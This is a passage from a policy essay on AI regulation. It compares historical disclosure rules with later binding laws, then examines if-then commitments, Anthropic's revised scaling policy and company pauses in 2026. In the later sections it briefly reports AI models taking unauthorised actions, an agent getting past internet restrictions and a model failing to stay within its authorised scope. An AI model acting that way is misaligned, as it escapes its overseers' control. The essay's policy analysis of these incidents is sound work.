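These reasons support different conclusions. If the main problem was ignorance about the risks, transparency was the right policy at the time, but if it was political, transparency may have been a poor substitute for a stronger policy that Anthropic couldn't get. Amodei seems to believe both, so his account can't establish whether stricter rules in 2024 would have done more good than harm.

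He changed his position mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding security flaws in software. He now wants mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. He also thinks governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

Amodei's change of mind is some evidence that people who begin with modest rules will support stronger ones when the danger becomes more visible. He called for binding rules about five months after most of SB 53 took effect. His change of mind is weaker evidence that transparency laws cause such shifts, because he attributes it to the abilities of Anthropic's own model, which the company could have discovered even if no state had passed a disclosure law. He was also unusually easy to persuade, since he had expected these dangers for years. A chief executive's support doesn't put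 a rule into force, and a legislator who doubted the dangers in 2024 might need much more evidence.

Amodei also still favors building up gradually. He thinks AI may soon need much stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear materials, but he doesn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves". He would regulate the dangers emerging today and prepare to respond faster to the next ones. A critic with short timelines could reply that he waited for evidence once, that governments ended up a year late by his own estimate, and that a year could be too long at the next stage.

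### Do modest laws lead to stronger ones?

Winter and Bullock tell people who want strict regulation to support the modest measures anyway and keep campaigning for more. Bullock (2026) accepts that such people will think radical optionality doesn't go far enough, but expects them to prefer it to the status quo. Supporting modest measures is good advice as long as passing a modest law doesn't make a strict one less likely, which could happen if the modest law uses up the available political attention.

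The invented regret table can show how large that effect would have to be. With short timelines, standing authority prevented 40 points of loss. Suppose the low-regret package prevents another 5, whether or not the government also has standing authority. Passing the package would then be a mistake under short timelines only if it lowered the chance of getting standing authority in time by more than 12.5 percentage points (5 divided by 40). If the package prevented only 1 point of loss, the threshold would be 2.5 percentage points.

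Illinois offers the best recent evidence that modest laws can lead to stronger ones. Its legislators largely followed the California and New York laws, then added annual audits. An existing text gives legislators something to copy, and companies that already comply with it have less reason to fight a small addition. But Illinois may have gone further simply because AI had advanced, and audits are still a much weaker measure than a power to stop a model.

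New York's experience points the other way, since its legislators cut the fines and dropped the audit requirement. Brundage blames industry lobbying for weakening both the New York and California laws, and notes that political groups formed in 2025 specifically to oppose AI regulation. If modest laws provoke this much opposition, asking for something stronger at the same time may provoke less additional opposition than expected. But a stronger bill might also have failed completely, as SB 1047 did.

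A modest law can do harm, most clearly by blocking stronger ones. Bommasani and colleagues describe how weak federal cigarette rules overrode tougher state efforts. Congress could do the same with AI by passing a disclosure law that prevents states from going further. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so legislators would be unlikely to correct such a mistake quickly. They want Congress to override state AI laws only after it has decided what federal rule should replace them.

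None of this evidence measures how much a disclosure law changes the chance of a binding one. There are few state examples, and AI was advancing rapidly while legislators debated the laws. It seems reasonable to support modest laws that leave room for stronger ones, and to oppose any that would block stronger laws in exchange for a little more disclosure.

### If only two or three years remain

Of these measures, disclosure has the strongest case if timelines are short, because legislatures can put requirements into effect quickly, as California did with SB 53. Whistleblower protections and confidential reports to a federal agency can start about as fast. Audits that begin in 2028 may come too late, unless companies agree to start them sooner.

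Only some ways of building government expertise would still work if transformative AI arrives within a few years. A new agency with its own career staff may not be ready in time, but governments can give more money to their existing institutes, borrow experts from universities and companies, and agree in advance whom to call in an emergency. They would also have to follow Brundage in limiting what those people work on.

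The warning about badly written rules still applies, but on a short timeline it is more a reason to write narrow rules than to wait. If transformative AI is three years away, a government that waits a year will learn something but lose a third of its time to act. It can reduce the risk of error by regulating only the few largest developers and the most serious dangers, and by setting a date for the rules to expire.

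The case for building up from modest measures fails where it leaves decisions about binding powers for later. Winter and Bullock argue that governments must build institutions before they need them because institutions take years to build. Laws can take years too, and Amodei expects that AI could go from an "amusing toy" to a workforce of geniuses in the time Congress needs to act. On short timelines, these delays are a reason to give experts some legal authority before a crisis, as well as to hire them.

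Winter and Bullock's best reason for holding back is their fear that governments will abuse new powers. They believe the American government has already misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. That fear is a good reason to write any new power narrowly, with review by courts and legislators, but it isn't clearly a reason to create none. They themselves expect an unprepared government to respond more heavily in an emergency, and a government without a narrow power to stop one dangerous model would probably use the broad emergency powers they fear.

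## How quickly earlier disclosure rules led to binding ones

A government that starts with disclosure rules is counting on binding ones to follow in time if it needs them. Earlier governments did the same with medicines, factory pollution, cigarettes and food. The table shows what followed seven American disclosure rules, with each lag measured from the year of the disclosure rule to the year of the binding one.

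| Disclosure rule | Binding rule | Lag | Main trigger | Did disclosure help to cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drug labelling, 1906 | Proof that new drugs are safe, 1938 | 32 years | 107 deaths from an untested medicine | A little |
| Same | Proof that new drugs work, 1962 | 56 years | Birth defects in Europe | Hardly |
| Hazard labels on household chemicals, 1960 | Bans on products too dangerous for a label, 1966 | 6 years | The limits of labels | Probably |
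| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Controls on 189 air pollutants, 1990 | 4 years | First national data, and a clean air bill | Yes |
| Cigarette warnings, 1965 | Federal authority over tobacco products, 2009 | 44 years | A compromise between health groups and Philip Morris | No, it probably caused delay |
| Trans fat labels, 2003 | Order to remove trans fats, 2015 | 12 years, or 15 to the main deadline in 2018 | Scientific evidence and petitions | Partly |
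| Company disclosures to investors, 1933 | No federal approval of investments on their merits | None after 93 years | | |
| Greenhouse gas reports, 2009 | Limits for existing power plants, 2015 | 6 years, but the limits never took effect | A court ruling and a president's policy | Hardly |

If disclosure leads to restriction, the disclosed information should have helped bring about the binding rule. In some of these cases a disaster was the main reason for the rule, and in others Congress used disclosure in place of something stronger.

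### Deaths that changed drug law

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and falsely labelled products and required medicine labels to name certain dangerous ingredients, such as alcohol and opium. It didn't require companies to test anything. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who had campaigned for the law, expected his chemists to find violations by testing products and explain them to the companies, which would then comply.

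In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered false statements about what a medicine contained but not about what it cured. Congress responded a year later by banning false claims of a cure made with intent to defraud buyers, but intent was difficult to prove, according to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. By 1933 the FDA, the successor to Wiley's bureau, was asking for a new law. It exhibited harmful products that were legal under the old one, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it. Even so, the bill remained in Congress for five years.

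In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold it without testing its safety. It killed 107 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. President Roosevelt signed a new law in June 1938, about eight months after the first deaths, and companies have since had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, the public outcry pushed the bill through Congress and reshaped its provisions on drugs.

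The labelling law helped a little. The FDA had learned where the law's gaps were over decades of enforcing it, so Congress had a bill to pass when the outcry came. But years of evidence about those gaps hadn't been enough to get the bill passed before then.

The next disaster involved thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe but fewer in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the market. Newspapers reported her role in July 1962, and by October Congress had required companies to prove that new drugs are effective, not only safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly because of its prices. The birth defects had nothing to do with whether thalidomide worked as a sleeping pill, but the disaster helped pass a requirement that its supporters already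 wanted for other reasons.

Congress acted within months of both disasters, largely because somebody had already drafted a bill. Australia had no such bill when it learned of the Medicare breach, and it doesn't expect to introduce one until 2027. New drug laws were also slow to reach products already on sale. In 1966 the FDA was only starting to have experts check whether 4,000 drugs approved since 1938 worked.

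### Public data on toxic pollution

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following August, a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 residents to hospital. Congress responded in October 1986 with a disclosure rule. Factories had to report every year how much of each listed chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to publish the figures in a Toxics Release Inventory. The first reports were due in July 1988, according to EPA's *TRI Program Milestones* (2015).

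The EPA already had the power to limit toxic air pollution but had barely used it. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, report that in 20 years the agency listed eight pollutants or groups of pollutants and regulated some sources of seven. One reason was a dispute about how strict the standards had to be. Some environmental groups read the law as requiring zero emissions of anything that causes cancer, which would have closed many major industries. Many observers also assumed the pollution mainly harmed factory workers.

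The first national figures came out in April 1989 and showed that factories had put 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987. "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act," said William Reilly, the head of the EPA, in the announcement (EPA (1989)). Congress passed one in November 1990. The act itself listed 189 pollutants, so the EPA could no longer avoid regulating them by leaving them off its own list. Garrett and Winner write that the inventory revealed the true extent of the emissions for the first time and increased public pressure for regulation.

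This case is the best evidence in the table that disclosure can lead to restriction. The law came four years after the disclosure rule and only 19 months after the first data. But the data were not the only cause. EPA's *Overview* explains that President Bush's proposal built on bills from the 1980s and also dealt with acid rain and urban smog. Reilly promised the bill on the day he released the figures, so the administration was presumably already working on it. Congress would probably have passed some clean air law anyway, and the inventory more likely explains why that law was so much tougher on toxic pollutants.

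Congress acted even though nobody knew how many people the pollution was killing. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* gives two estimates of annual cancer deaths in consecutive paragraphs, 1,000 to 3,000 and roughly 300 to 1,500. The figures on releases were also incomplete. EPA estimated in its *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990) that up to a third of the facilities that should have reported had not.

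The figures were still useful because they were public and identified each factory. The agency used them to negotiate 80% cuts in toxic air emissions from the 40 worst plants before the new law passed. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, credit the inventory with a 45% fall in releases of the listed chemicals between 1988 and 1995. Some of the early fall may have come from changes in reporting rather than lower releases. At the ten facilities that reported the largest decreases in 1988, about two-thirds of the reduction came from better estimates and a better understanding of the reporting rules.

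The restrictions took much longer to reach every factory than the law took to pass. Congress gave the EPA up to ten years to write all the standards, and existing factories could get up to three more years to comply, so the last of them could comply as late as 2003, 17 years after the disclosure rule. In *Air Toxics*, Hardenbergh (2002) still described significant unresolved issues in carrying out the programme.

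### Labels that led to bans

Trans fats, which come mainly from partially hydrogenated oils, increase the risk of heart disease. In 2003 the FDA ordered food companies to list them on nutrition labels starting in 2006. Denmark restricted the fats themselves in 2003, according to *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic*, and New York City banned them from restaurants in 2007. The FDA did not order their removal nationally until 2015, and it gave companies until June 2018 to comply, with extra time for certain uses.

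Labelling did a lot of good in the meantime. Mondaq's *FDA Makes Final Determination on Partially Hydrogenated Oils* cites an FDA estimate that Americans' trans fat consumption fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, which the agency attributed to the labels and the industry's response to them. *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* also gives some credit to local restrictions and growing evidence of harm, so the labels were probably not the only cause. They must still have made the later order easier to accept, because many companies had already changed their recipes.

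The FDA acted without a disaster forcing its decision. Its *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2015) relied on feeding experiments, long-term studies and expert panel reviews, and was partly a response to citizen petitions. The agency didn't need a new law, because under existing law an ingredient needs approval once experts no longer agree that it is safe.

The FDA had standing authority over trans fats but was slow to use it. The Institute of Medicine had recommended in 2005, ten years before the order, that people eat as little trans fat as possible. Kelsey had a much easier task with thalidomide, because its maker couldn't sell it without the FDA's approval, which she only had to withhold. To take a product off the market, an official must build a case against it while people go on using it.

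Congress moved from labels to bans faster for household chemicals. A 1960 law required prominent warnings on hazardous products, and in 1966 Congress banned toys and other articles so dangerous that no label could give adequate warning. Trying to write the warnings probably helped show which products needed a ban.

### Warnings in place of restrictions

In January 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed strict rules on cigarette advertising. Congress instead passed a law in 1965 that put a warning on the side of each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* reports that the warnings originally proposed mentioned cancer, heart disease and death, but political pressure from the industry weakened them.

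The same law prohibited any other health warning on the pack and, for several years, any requirement to put one in advertisements. In 1969, Congress passed a second law that stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons (CDC, *Legislation*). Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that the tobacco companies gained far more from the 1965 law than they lost. The law blocked stronger local rules and gave the companies a defence in court against smokers who became ill.

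The second law also banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio. Glantz and colleagues consider even this a mistake, because it ended broadcasters' obligation to balance those advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, which had affected people more than the advertisements did.

Congress then left tobacco out of its laws on controlled substances (1970), consumer products (1972) and toxic chemicals (1976). In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2000, partly because it concluded from Congress's earlier tobacco laws that Congress hadn't meant the FDA to have this power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). The weaker earlier laws therefore helped defeat a stronger rule. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, with the support of Philip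 Morris, the largest cigarette company, but didn't allow the agency to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

It's hard to know what would have happened without the 1965 law. The historian Allan Brandt told History.com that the rules were very weak but showed that the political system could regulate a powerful industry. The Federal Trade Commission's stricter proposal might have failed in court. But if the law had required the warning without forbidding anything stronger, cities and states could have gone further.

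The death toll didn't determine how fast Congress acted. After the 1937 elixir killed 107 people, Congress changed the law in eight months. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year by the time the FDA got authority over tobacco. The elixir's victims died within weeks of one another from an obvious cause, but no single day of smoking deaths looked like a disaster. Some AI dangers might also produce no single event for legislators to respond to, for example if a company gradually came to depend on systems that its staff couldn't check.

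Choosing a warning over a ban can turn out well. In 1977 Congress stopped the FDA from banning saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused cancer in laboratory animals, and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the way it caused tumours in rats doesn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. A ban would have kept saccharin off the market for years with little or no benefit.

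Securities law has the longest record of using disclosure as a permanent policy. After the stock market crash of 1929, the Securities Act of 1933 made companies that sell shares to the public reveal their finances and risks. Some states let officials reject offerings they considered unfair, but Congress chose not to give federal officials that power. Congress also made it illegal to tell buyers that the federal regulator had approved an investment's merits. In 1996 it stopped states from judging the merits of securities listed on the main national exchanges. Congress did later restrict some financial businesses directly, for example by limiting how much investment funds could borrow.

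Disclosure may work better for investments than for dangerous technology. An investor who reads about a bad company can decline to buy its shares, but a person harmed by an AI system that escaped from its developer had no such choice.

### Limits on power plants

Since 2009 the EPA has required large American emitters to report their greenhouse gases. In 2015 it issued limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Supreme Court suspended the limits in February 2016, before they took effect, and ruled in 2022 that the EPA had exceeded its authority. The agency issued a different rule in 2024 and, under a new president, proposed repealing it in 2025. It also proposed ending most of the reporting, so disclosure rules aren't always permanent either.

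The reports had little to do with the 2015 limits. A 2007 Supreme Court decision had allowed the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases, and the agency formally found them dangerous in December 2009, before it had received any reports under the new rule. Most large power plants had already been reporting their carbon dioxide emissions since the 1990s under an earlier law.

This case and the FDA's failed tobacco rule show the risk of relying on old laws for new problems. Bommasani and colleagues hope regulators can deal with some AI incidents under existing powers. That may work for a faulty medical device that contains AI. But an agency that tried to stop the training of a frontier model under a law written for something else could spend years in court and might lose.

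### What the sample leaves out

These seven rules are well-known examples, not a random sample. Five of them led to the binding rule in the table, with a median lag of 12 years to the first one. The other two have gone 17 and 93 years without producing a lasting rule of that kind. A median based only on the five leaves out the cases in which escalation took longest or never happened. Including all seven raises the median to more than 17 years, and to 32 if limits for existing power plants take that long.

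The lags also depend on which later rule is treated as binding. Using the broadcasting ban for cigarettes would shorten their lag from 44 years to about four. The table uses the FDA's authority because it covers the product itself, which is closer to a power to stop an AI model than an advertising ban is.

If labels or published figures reduce the harm enough, there is less need for a restriction, so a long lag doesn't always mean that the disclosure rule failed. The fall in trans fat consumption before 2015 is an example.

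### Industries that began with licences

A sample of disclosure rules also leaves out industries that went straight to binding rules. In 1901 thirteen children in St. Louis died after doctors gave them a diphtheria treatment contaminated with tetanus. Congress responded in 1902 by requiring makers of vaccines and similar products to have a federal licence, four years before it passed the labelling law for other medicines.

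Federal regulation of civil aviation also began with licensing. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft used in interstate commerce. Many aviation companies wanted these rules because crashes were frightening away customers and investors. A legislature can therefore require approval from the start if the harm is visible or the industry needs public confidence.

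These examples weaken the idea that disclosure has to come first, but they don't show that strict rules can come before any evidence of danger. By 1926 people had been flying aeroplanes for more than 20 years, and the regulator had plenty of crashes to learn from. Licensing also didn't prevent every disaster. In 1955 a polio vaccine that the authorities thought was safe was linked to about 260 cases of polio.

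### AI laws since 2025

State legislatures have moved quickly on AI. Illinois's audit law of July 2026 came ten months after California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a much shorter gap than any lag in the table.

Evidence from SB 53 can't explain much of that speed, because most of the law had been in force for only six months and California won't publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual outside audits. Since Illinois was considering audits before California's law passed, its audit requirement is weaker evidence that disclosure rules lead to binding ones than the order of the laws suggests.

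The fair comparison with the table is the time from SB 53 to an American law that lets officials stop a dangerous model, because audits aren't binding restrictions. More than a year after SB 53, no such law exists. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 wasn't based on the state laws.

If AI regulation follows the fastest case in the table, a binding law would arrive in 2029. At the median pace of the five successful cases, it would arrive in 2037. A 2029 law would be just in time for general AI in November 2030, the Metaculus forecast, if it took effect quickly. Both dates would be too late for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which Lifland and colleagues consider likely.

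Waiting for the audits leads to a similar date. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so the first results may not appear until early 2029. Congress passed a law 19 months after the first pollution figures appeared. If legislators acted as quickly on the audit results, they would pass a law in the second half of 2030.

Binding rules could follow disclosure rules faster for AI than they did in the older cases. Legislators can copy one another's bills, the incidents of 2026 have attracted much attention, and some of the leading companies are asking for mandatory rules. But a company can support regulation out of self-interest. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 tobacco law, while its competitors opposed it because they feared it would strengthen Philip Morris's position.

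The states will also remove companies' names from the yearly summaries of AI incidents they publish. The pollution inventory was effective because it showed people which nearby factory was releasing what. Publishing the companies' names after a delay, while withholding sensitive technical details, would make the AI laws more like the inventory, the one case in which public data clearly helped to produce a strong restriction.

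A disaster might well shorten the lag to a few months, but the first AI disaster could come too late for a new law to help, or be too large to recover from. Even a smaller disaster would lead to a good law quickly only if someone had already written the bill, as the FDA and its allies had by 1937. Legislators could go further and pass the restriction in advance, to take effect when a stated danger appears.

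## Commitments that tighten when a danger appears

A restriction that takes effect only when a stated danger appears is an if-then commitment. Most of the existing ones are voluntary promises by AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation. (He is married to Anthropic's president.) A full commitment has four parts:

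- a threshold, meaning an ability that would make an AI model dangerous
- a test of whether a model has that ability or is close to it
- a safeguard that the developer must have in place if it does
- a halt to release, and if necessary to development, if the developer can't provide the safeguard

In Karnofsky's main example, the threshold is the ability to guide an amateur through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and would have a better than roughly 10% chance of success with the model's help. The developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it. It could store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't keep the model at all.

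Only some dangers justify this much preparation. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The threat should also require safeguards that are expensive or slow to prepare, since a developer can adopt a cheap safeguard now.

### A cyber threshold, worked through

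The threshold can be Critical, OpenAI's highest level of concern about hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Suppose a developer turns this into a test with 20 copies of well-defended networks, and treats a model as dangerous if it could break into at least half of all such networks by itself. The required safeguards are sealed test environments, strong protection for the weights, constant monitoring and filters on hacking requests. If they aren't ready, the developer stops training and using the model. (The test and its numbers are invented.)

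| Break-ins out of 20 | Plausible true success rate (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25% | Below the threshold |
| 6 | 12–54% | Inconclusive |
| 12 | 36–81% | Inconclusive |
| 17 | 62–97% | Above the threshold |

The commitment has to state what happens after 6 or 12 break-ins, since the true rate could then be above or below one half. The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. If the developer may continue until the test proves danger, it has to act only at 15 break-ins, but if it must rule danger out, it has to act at 6.

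If the model broke into 60 of 200 networks in a larger test, the interval would narrow to 24–37%, which is below the threshold. But it takes time to build 200 realistic networks, and the developer has to decide what the model may do in the meantime. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. The model might do better with different instructions or tools, or it might have done well only because it had seen similar networks in training.

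Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards apply once tests suggest a model is near the threshold. He also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. If a model passes them, nobody has a practical way left to show that it is safe, and he thinks the developer should probably act as if it were dangerous.

OpenAI found in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls without waiting for a firmer answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule for when a monitoring system reports a likely violation of an important security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30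 minutes that the alarm is false. After the August finding, OpenAI extended this rule to all use of Astra with software tools. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

### Why people who disagree about timelines can accept one

Karnofsky presents if-then commitments as a compromise that people can accept without agreeing on whether or when dangerous models will arrive. Those who think such models are coming soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who think they are decades away, or will never exist, can expect developers to do little more than run some tests. A company can also use the threshold to plan, for instance by hiring security staff two years before it expects to need them.

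The invented regret table shows why an if-then law could be attractive. Suppose its loss is 3 if timelines are long, the same as standing authority, and 40 if they are short, the same as licensing. The only policy in the table that would then do better is the low-regret package under long timelines, with a loss of 1. But if the trigger fails, the loss under short timelines is 100. The trigger would have to work in time in at least two-thirds of cases for the average loss under short timelines to be no higher than 60, which is the loss from standing authority when officials use it promptly.

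Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be good enough by then to contain them. He also thinks such commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks could improve their defences after the first losses.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

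In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic (2026) says this commitment pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic turned on the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. It says it has applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

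Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. The policy now promises a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, and it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. It has made no promise to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the kind of race that people with short timelines tend to expect.

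Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change. First, its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it might need later are beyond any one company. According to a RAND report, protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

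The policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and it applies to any voluntary pledge. Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early pledges could include an escape clause for when competitors don't pause.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views, not Anthropic's, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still think it broke its commitments. Anthropic probably complied with the policy's text, but people who had counted on the pledge to produce a pause were right to feel they had lost something. Under version 3.0, the company can publish a new policy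 on the same day it takes effect.

### Thresholds that companies can move

Anthropic had changed its thresholds before. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the normal interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to test well. In May 2025, the month it turned on the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft of the model weights by sophisticated insiders. Not every change weakened the policy, since Anthropic also added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for AI that helps state weapons programmes.

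In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky argues that companies should publish imperfect commitments and revise them often as they gain experience, much as they do with software, because fully researched standards could take decades. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new danger. But a company learns the most about a threshold when one of its models is close to it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving the threshold.

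OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, allowed further development only if a model's risk was "high" or lower after safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company began rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI describes the new safeguards as tougher, and they may well be, but outsiders can't rely on a threshold to stop a company that can change it first.

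What people find alarming can also change. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitments people might have written in 2020, and argues that AI has already crossed several likely red lines, such as behaviour that looks deceptive. It's easy to choose such lines in hindsight, and some may have been poor signs of danger. Still, if a threshold is written down, people at least have to explain why they no longer think it matters.

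### Why companies held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or paused work several times in 2026, and only some of these decisions came from an earlier commitment.

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

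Other decisions followed incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's new precautions, including a two-week pause in some training, to the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models in late September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions.

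OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, attributes the decision to the company's safety standards.

Anthropic then delayed the start of its next system's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards a law he wants Congress to pass.

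Companies don't publish their full deliberations, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

| Decision | Main reason | Prior commitment or fresh judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Possible Critical cyber ability | Prior commitment |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | Hugging Face attack and Astra finding | Mostly fresh judgement |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks, summer | Unauthorised actions by its models | Fresh judgement |
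| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber features, September | Confirmed Critical ability | Prior commitment to add safeguards, fresh judgement about which ones |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Agent evades internet restrictions | Fresh judgement |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | Mostly fresh judgement, under general standards |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, autumn | Security and alignment | Fresh judgement |

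Only the two Astra decisions clearly followed from a published capability threshold. They are evidence that an if-then commitment can slow a company down, though OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning and judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

The other decisions show that companies sometimes hold back without a specific promise, as Anthropic did twice after dropping its pledge. This makes the loss of the pledge look less serious, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check the new one. The author still believes the company moved something, because it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

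Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. This trigger is much easier to identify than a dangerous ability, because the company knows when training ends. An exemption for safety research weakens the promise, because much of that work could also make models more capable and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

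### Rivals who have promised nothing

A careful company can lose its lead to one that has made no commitment. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers hear about it and pause related work too. They resume only after analysing the danger and meeting safety thresholds. The simplest version is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

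Uncertain tests make this kind of cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed, because each had less reason to expect the others to pay. AI companies that disagree about whether a model is dangerous could fail to cooperate in the same way.

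Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The registry would make promises easier to compare, and the bond would make them more expensive to break, but somebody would still have to establish that the trigger had been met.

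OpenAI has also called for shared thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check.

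Verification also has to keep up with the models. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to confirming it, probably helped by being able to run hacking tests entirely on computers. Laboratory studies of biological risk take longer. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 during a six-month study. By the time the study produces a clear result, the developer might already have replaced the model.

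### Researchers' objections to red lines

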